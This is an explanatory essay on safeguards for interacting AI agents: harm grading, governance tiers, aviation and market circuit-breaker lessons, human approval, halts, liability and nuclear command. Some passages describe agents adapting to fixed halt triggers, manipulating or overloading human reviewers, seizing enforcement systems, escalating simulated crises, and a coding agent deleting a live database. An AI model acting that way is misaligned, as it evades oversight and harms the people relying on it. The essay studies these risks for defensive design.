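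AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds instead. For example, they may test how much more a model helps people make a dangerous biological agent than an internet search does, and add safeguards if it helps too much. Caputo and colleagues note that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. The tests also depend on the wider environment, because a model's help is more dangerous if a skilled group is trying to misuse it.

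The European Union's AI Act grades systems mainly by their intended use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and the safe operation of the electricity supply. Chatbots and some other systems must disclose that they are AI, and most of the rest have few or no duties. General-purpose models have separate rules, which are stricter for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

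The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should therefore check the current text of the law before relying on these dates.

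All of these schemes grade a single model or application. Caputo and colleagues want developers to consider scenarios in which systems interact, but they still assign each system to a tier separately, and they say it is hard to determine what unforeseen harm several systems might cause together. The Future of Life Institute counts how many of three strengths a system has (autonomy, generality and intelligence), which doesn't capture interactions either.

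Such schemes can miss harm that many agents cause together. Suppose an agent buys electricity for a home battery when the price is low and sells it when the price is high. The battery can supply 5 kilowatts, so the worst the agent can do alone is probably to waste its owner's money. But if 200,000 of these agents respond to the same price at the same moment, they switch a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station. That could cause a blackout, even though each agent would get a low grade.

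The assessor should therefore grade the interaction by considering every agent that can affect the same resource and the worst they could do together. Gomez and Machado come closer to this in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, which proposes that investigators decide whether an incident belongs to a pattern of related events before grading its severity on a five-level scale. It also proposes alerts about near misses that reveal a risk to other developers or countries. But incident reports arrive after the agents are in use, which is too late if the first failure is a catastrophe.

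### Who can impose a safeguard

The Australian study does start from interactions. Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute, published it in August 2026. They divide interactions into three tiers according to the minimum governance that the agents have in common:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation deploys every agent, so it can inspect, change or stop any of them.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations accept common rules and use shared infrastructure, as sellers do in an online marketplace. Each controls only its own agents, while the marketplace can control what passes between them.
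- **Open environments:** the agents meet on public infrastructure and nobody has authority over all of them.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the study, describes two options for an organisation in an open environment. It can trust nobody and tightly restrict what its agent does, or it can let the agent deal only with others that meet the same voluntary standards. Checking whether agents meet those standards requires identity registers, reputation systems and other infrastructure that is not yet widely established.

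These tiers don't measure harm. A company that runs a dangerous laboratory entirely with its own agents has singular governance, while a teenager whose agent trades football stickers with strangers is in an open environment. Reid and colleagues treat severity separately, saying that high stakes justify more and stronger controls, but they leave the choice of controls to the organisation that deploys the agents. This makes sense for a general framework, but that organisation may not bear most of the harm. The laboratory with £2 million in assets, for example, had little reason to prevent £100 million of damage.

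The two scales work well together because severity determines how strong a safeguard must be, while the governance tier determines who can put it in place. The table shows one way to combine them.

| | One organisation | Several under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor, reversible harm** | Ordinary tests and records | Reputation, refunds | Low spending limits |
| **Serious, mostly recoverable harm** | Independent safeguard, tests of all agents together | The same, plus shared monitoring and deposits | Fewer permissions, until only minor harm is possible |
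| **Grave or irreversible harm** | No single failure may cause it, and outsiders inspect | The same for every member, under binding rules | No deployment until enforceable common rules exist |

Some safeguards only work if somebody has authority over both agents. If nobody does, the parties can agree on common rules, reduce their agents' permissions until the worst possible harm is minor, or keep the agents out of the interaction.

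The two scales aren't fully independent. If an agent orders 1,000 unnecessary chairs from its own company's warehouse, the company can send them back, but if it orders them from another firm, the company may need that firm's consent or a court's help to return them. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-boundary irreversibility". An assessor should therefore grade the harm again whenever an agent starts to deal with outsiders.

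A company may also be wrong about its tier. It might build a customer service agent to serve people, but then customers start sending their own agents. The company now has agents in its system that it doesn't govern, even though it hasn't changed anything.

### Office supplies, a power grid and two militaries

The following comparison applies both scales to three cases. It is only an illustration, and the limits and targets in it are invented.

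| | Buying office supplies | Balancing a power grid | Advising rival militaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical failure** | The seller's agent reads "10 boxes" as "10 pallets" | Many agents react to the same price and cause a blackout | Each agent mistakes the other side's precautions for an attack |
| **Worst harm** | Lost money, mostly refundable | Deaths and damaged equipment, though the power comes back | War, possibly nuclear |
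| **Shared governance** | Marketplace rules | Grid operator's rules | None, unless the states agree on some |
| **Mechanisms** | Reputation, contracts with refunds | Penalties, with the grid operator as mediator | Treaty limits with inspections, direct contact between governments |
| **Permissions** | Approved goods, up to £500 per order | Changes in power within the operator's limits | Reading and advising only, with no access to weapons |
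| **Evidence** | 3,000 simulated orders, regular price checks | Simulations of all agents together, a verified safeguard | Inspection of everything the agent can reach, war games to find faults |

**Office supplies.** This case is close to current practice. Reid and colleagues report that agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, although people still represent the suppliers. If a buying agent completes 3,000 realistic simulated orders without a serious mistake, the company using it can be 95% confident that it makes such mistakes in fewer than one in 1,000 orders. With a limit of £500 per order, the expected loss is then below 50p per order, and there is little reason to demand more evidence.

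A standard order form that requires a unit for every quantity would prevent the mistake about boxes and pallets. The company should also grade the agent again if the agent's list of approved goods grows, because an agent that can buy laboratory chemicals may need very different safeguards from one that can buy paper, even if both run on the same model.

Automated trading is already normal on the power grid too. Reid and colleagues mention Tesla's Autobidder, which bids in the electricity market on behalf of the Hornsdale battery in South Australia. Penalties would help, but a company may be unable to pay for the damage from a blackout. The grid operator could therefore also act as a mediator that accepts the agents' bids and scales them back whenever the total change in power would be too large.

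This safeguard has to work all the time, so IEC 61508 measures it in dangerous failures per hour. A target of one dangerous failure in 2,000 years is one in about 17.5 million hours, which is level 3. Confirming this by testing would take about 52 million hours without a failure. The operator could shorten the test by running 6,000 copies of the safeguard for a year, but a software fault could affect them all at once. It would be better to keep the program simple enough for engineers to verify, and to add a second safeguard that works differently.

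**Rival militaries.** This is the most serious case, and it has the weakest shared governance. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and Gomez and Machado also leave military uses out of their criteria. Testing can't make up for weak governance, because the models in the simulated crises were so sensitive to wording and rules, but war games are still useful for finding faults.

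Inspectors can more easily establish which systems an agent can access than how well it will reason. If it has no connection to weapons, it can't fire them, however badly it reasons. But an agent that only gives advice can still do harm through the people who listen to it. Two agents that each advise a slightly stronger response could lead their governments into a war without controlling anything. Each government should therefore keep independent human analysts and have them assess the situation before they see the agent's advice.

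A government may object that an agent limited to advice is too slow if the other side's agent can act. A treaty could ban both sides from connecting their agents to weapons, but compliance would be harder to verify than with a limit on missiles, because a software update could restore the connection overnight. Until the two sides can reliably check each other, each will have to rely mainly on the limits it sets for its own agent.

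## Limits, halts and human approval during an interaction

The program that guards the hospitals' blood store acts when an agent places a bad order. Other safeguards that work during an interaction can delay an agent, refer a decision to a person, or stop everyone at once. Aviation and stock markets have used such safeguards for decades, and investigators have studied their failures in detail.

### When a person overrides half of a plan

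Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which works without help from the ground. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, uses the replies to calculate their distance, direction and altitude, and recalculates every second how soon each will be at its closest. At high altitude, it warns the pilots when about 48 seconds remain and tells them to climb or descend when 35 remain. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so if one tells its crew to climb, the other tells its crew to descend. If that isn't enough, TCAS can call for a steeper manoeuvre or reverse both instructions.

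Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, 35 seconds from meeting, and the pilots take five seconds to react. In the remaining 30 seconds, an aircraft climbing or descending at the standard rate of 1,500 feet per minute moves 750 feet. If one crew follows its instruction, the vertical gap between the aircraft depends on what the other crew does.

| What the other crew does | Vertical gap |
|---|---|
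| Follows its instruction | 1,500 feet |
| Stays level | 750 feet |
| Does the opposite | 0 feet |

Doing the opposite is therefore worse than doing nothing. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots near the German town of Überlingen. Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs what happened second by second.

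Both crews got a traffic warning 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. As they began to descend, they got a TCAS instruction to climb, and the Boeing's crew got one to descend. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out the instruction to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order and misinformed them about which side the other aircraft was on. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and reported their descent, but the controller didn't hear them. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

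The Zurich controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the visual collision alarm. Controllers in Karlsruhe got an alarm about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich eleven times. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with Zurich first.

The rules for pilots conflicted. German guidance warned them never to manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction, while the Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's orders above TCAS. Controllers had no automatic link showing them the instructions TCAS had given the crews. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that in November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS instructions precedence over the controller's.

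Suppose two hospitals' AI agents agree that one hospital will take tonight's blood delivery and the other tomorrow's. If a manager at the second hospital can't see this agreement and orders tonight's blood too, the override could cause the shortage the agents had avoided. The manager should see the agreement before changing it, and any change should alert both hospitals.

The Überlingen collision doesn't show that machines should generally overrule people. TCAS does one narrow job under common rules, and pilots have no time to negotiate. An agent that buys office supplies usually has time to wait for a human.

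### The flash crash and the five-second pause

Unlike an aircraft in mid-air, a market can be stopped. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The official findings explain how this sale set off the flash crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates the findings to that September, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes them at length.

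The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It therefore sold faster when trading grew busier, even if panic was the cause. After 13 minutes, it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' remaining orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in these contracts for five seconds, a long time for a trading program. It acts when a cascade of orders would move the price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades until it reopened with an auction. Prices steadied and soon began to recover. According to the regulators' findings, reproduced in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), the pause gave traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset.

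The pause covered only one market, and between 2:40 and 3:00 that afternoon, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The regulators also warn that a market can be left without buyers when many traders withdraw together, even if one trader's withdrawal would have little effect. Developers could cause such a mass withdrawal by giving every agent the sensible rule "stop trading if prices look strange".

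### Do trading halts calm people?

The US also halts its whole stock market after a large fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the current rules.

| Fall in the index | Response |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | Market closes for the rest of the day |

A smaller safeguard covers individual shares. If a share's price reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

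A halt might calm a panic, but investors who expect one may also rush to sell before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, by Vereckey, describes a model of this effect by Chen and three co-authors. In the model, investors fear being stuck with shares during a halt, so they sell as prices approach the threshold that triggers it, which makes the halt more likely. In futures data from 2013 to 2020, volatility and trading both increased near the threshold, as the model predicts. But bad news could have caused both the falling prices and the volatility, so the data alone don't prove that the threshold was responsible.

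The market hit the 7% threshold four times in March 2020. In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the World Federation of Exchanges reports that traders held back just before these halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation represents the exchanges that run the halts, so it has an interest in this result. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility just after trading reopened, but also more buying of the worst-hit shares. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that falls seemed to accelerate as the market neared the threshold, though on three of the four days the market then stayed near that level for most of the session.

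Longer closures and tighter thresholds look riskier. *An experimental study of circuit breakers* found, in nine laboratory markets, that people traded earlier when a large price move could close the market. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% price move and a closure for the day after a 7% move. Trading hit the limits on two of the first four days, and the government dropped the scheme. Chen recommends wider thresholds in markets that are normally volatile, and triggers based on signs of disorder instead of price alone.

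The evidence moderately favours short, rare pauses, but four halts in one month are too few to be conclusive. It is even less clear how AI agents would respond, because they could predict a halt and act on the prediction much faster than most investors.

### Limits and delays for AI agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of market halts to AI agents. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first emerge from a network of agents with different skills. No single agent would have all the abilities, so testing agents one at a time could miss what the network can do. They therefore propose controlled markets with four layers of protection: the market's rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They acknowledge that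 many of these measures are still undeveloped.

The table shows how the main safeguards could become stricter as severity rises.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Response | Stricter version for graver harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | An action exceeds a set amount | Refuse it | A lower limit across all of a principal's agents |
| **Delay** | An action would be hard to undo | Hold it so that someone can cancel | A longer wait, then approval |
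| **Human approval** | An action is risky or unfamiliar | Wait for a person's decision | Two people who judge separately |
| **Isolation** | An agent behaves abnormally | Cut its access and keep its records | Include its copies and helpers |
| **General halt** | Activity across the system becomes dangerous | Slow or pause many agents | Act on weaker warning signs |

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total. An office-supplies agent restricted to £500 per order can still spend £500,000 on 1,000 orders, so it also needs a daily limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes industry guidance that recommends "blast-radius caps", which limit how much damage one fault can do, and automatic checks of every sensitive action against written rules. Reid and colleagues add that an agent delegating a task should pass on only the permissions the task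 requires, and that the system should check them again before each sensitive step. Without this second check, an agent could keep using a permission that its principal had withdrawn.

Limits can also block an action that somebody urgently needs. If a hospital's agent can order only 20 units of blood and a train crash creates a need for 40, a person on call must be able to raise the limit quickly.

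Delays work best when someone is likely to notice a mistake. Suppose each hour of waiting catches half the mistakes that remain. If an order has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake costing £1 million, and waiting costs £10 an hour, the total cost after h hours is

10h + 1,000 × 2^(−h)

If a mistake would cost £1 million, the best delay is about six hours. If it would cost £100 million, the best delay is just under 13 hours, so a hundredfold increase in harm only about doubles the wait. The delay is useful only if someone checks for mistakes during those hours. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents' shared rules include cancellation periods, so that both sides know when a deal becomes final.

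### When approval becomes a habit

When important decisions require human approval, agents can easily produce more requests than a person can judge. If 80 agents each make 30 requests a day, one reviewer working eight hours has 12 seconds for each. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers start to trust the system too much, approve by reflex and eventually lose the skills they need to spot errors. This can continue for a long time before an accident reveals it.

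A person who reviews only the riskiest requests can catch more serious mistakes than one who reviews them all. Suppose there are 2,400 requests a day, and the riskiest tenth contains 80% of the serious mistakes. Reviewing only those 240 gives the reviewer two minutes for each, instead of 12 seconds for each of the 2,400. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes at two minutes per request but only 30% at 12 seconds. Reviewing the riskiest tenth then catches 0.9 × 80% = 72% of all serious mistakes, compared with 30% for reviewing everything. However, nobody sees the 20% of serious mistakes in the requests that the software classed as low-risk.

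Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. Managers can test reviewers by mixing known errors into the requests and counting how many they catch. Reid and colleagues would also have people make some decisions themselves to keep up their skills.

A reviewer must also be able to stop the action, and silence shouldn't count as approval for anything irreversible. For the most serious actions, a second reviewer helps only if the two don't rely on the same summary.

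Tomašev and colleagues expect human approval to remain necessary for consequential decisions but doubt it will be enough. Highly capable agents might overload or manipulate the people who check them. Automatic limits should therefore still apply after a person approves an action, unless someone with separate authority changes them.

### Stopping agents without causing a second accident

*The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agentic system and argues that acting at only one of them leaves the rest of the system running, so the task may continue. It also criticises existing rules for giving several parties the power to stop an agent without coordinating them, and for not matching legal authority to technical ability. For example, an agent's owner might have the right to end a task that only a cloud company can fully stop.

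Reid and colleagues want the signal that shuts down an agent to reach every agent it started as well. Time limits provide a backup, because a forgotten agent will still stop when its time runs out. Tomašev and colleagues want systems to track delegated work and include a safe way to restart after a false alarm.

They propose graded halts for whole markets. If transactions rose suddenly, the market might charge more for each one or slow the busiest agents. In a wider emergency, it could pause all non-essential activity. The market would resume fully only after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. They also want some triggers to be secret and changeable, because agents may adapt to fixed ones. Such triggers might also weaken the magnet effect, but honest users would find it harder to prepare for a halt.

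A halt is worth its cost if the chance of real danger, p, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, H, exceeds the cost of halting, C:

p > C/H

If a halt costs £100,000 and would prevent £100 million of harm, it is worthwhile even at a 0.1% chance of that harm. Weak evidence should therefore be enough to trigger a halt when the potential harm is grave, so most of these halts will be false alarms. Operators need to expect this, or they may start ignoring the alarm.

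Halting agents can itself cause harm. If the 200,000 home batteries in the earlier example are supplying a gigawatt to the grid, stopping all their agents at once could cause the blackout the operator wanted to prevent. Withdrawing 2,000 batteries at a time would remove only 10 megawatts per step and give other power stations time to respond. Stopping a hospital's agent after it has cancelled one blood delivery but before it has booked the replacement could leave the hospital without either. Designers need to decide in advance how agents can stop safely, for example by going back to the last confirmed order.

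### Identity, reporting and who pays

An operator can't isolate an agent and its copies without knowing which agents belong together. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent an identity that nobody can forge, linked to a verified legal owner. Agents created by other agents would need the same link. Reid and colleagues want every identity to be traceable to a named person responsible for the agent's behaviour, and they oppose letting agents share login details. Knowing who is responsible for an agent doesn't show whether the agent is safe. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a company or a group of agents could take control of the central systems that enforce such rules.

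Agent identity makes incident reports more useful because investigators can connect failures across platforms. Reid and colleagues complain that public incident databases mostly contain dramatic accidents, such as a coding agent deleting a company's live database, while companies keep subtler failures private.

In aviation, a safety warning may have come too late to help prevent a collision. In January 2001, two airliners with 677 people on board nearly collided over Japan after a controller contradicted TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, according to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. Japan published its findings, including a request for clearer international rules, 11 days after the Überlingen collision. An earlier warning might have changed the rules before that collision, though nobody can know whether the Tupolev's crew would then have acted differently.

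The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026) combines these measures into five areas for action:

- **Identify:** give agents standard identities and keep registers of models.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with one another.
- **Monitor:** watch them continuously and contain problems automatically at machine speed.
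- **Report:** share incidents before they spread.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward care.

The memo, which grew out of a workshop with 40 experts, sets out a plan for building safeguards but does not show that they work. Participants in the foundation's follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), were still asking which organisations should carry out each part of the plan.

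Liability can affect whether anyone halts the agents. Suppose a marketplace would pay the whole £100,000 cost of a halt, but only 1%, or £1 million, of the £100 million in damage that could follow if it let the agents continue. It would halt only when the chance of damage exceeded 10%, instead of the 0.1% that would apply if it had to pay for all the damage. Making the marketplace liable for more of the damage would help, as would protecting it from claims over a reasonable halt that turns out to be a false alarm.

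It may be hard to say who caused a failure that involved many agents. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with company law, which can hold a firm responsible without blaming one employee. They propose similar structures for groups of agents, along with deposits for high-risk tasks and insurance premiums that rise with an agent's risk. Insurers could refuse to cover agents without adequate safeguards, which would keep those agents out of markets that require insurance. But safer agents may be slower and more expensive, so buyers will choose them only if they can recognise the extra safety or the rules require it.

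### Human control of nuclear weapons

Using nuclear weapons needs the strictest form of human approval because no later halt or payment can undo it. Models have also readily escalated simulated crises, which is another reason not to delegate the decision to them. Humans can be wrong too, but their independent judgement has been valuable before. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

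In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political statements, not treaties, and neither provides for inspections. The 2022 commitment also covers actions critical to informing the decision, while the Biden–Xi statement mentions only the decision itself. This difference matters because a leader could formally make the decision while relying entirely on an AI system's account of an attack.

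For their approval to be meaningful, people would need to examine the original evidence, get a separate assessment and have enough time to reject the system's advice. If they couldn't reach a decision, the weapons should stay where they are. Collision avoidance is the opposite case, because waiting for a person may cause a crash.

A government might object that waiting could let an enemy destroy its weapons first. Weapons that can survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines at sea, reduce the pressure to act quickly because leaders can still respond later. Human control therefore depends partly on how a country deploys its weapons, since a person with only a few minutes to decide may do little more than approve what the machine recommends.
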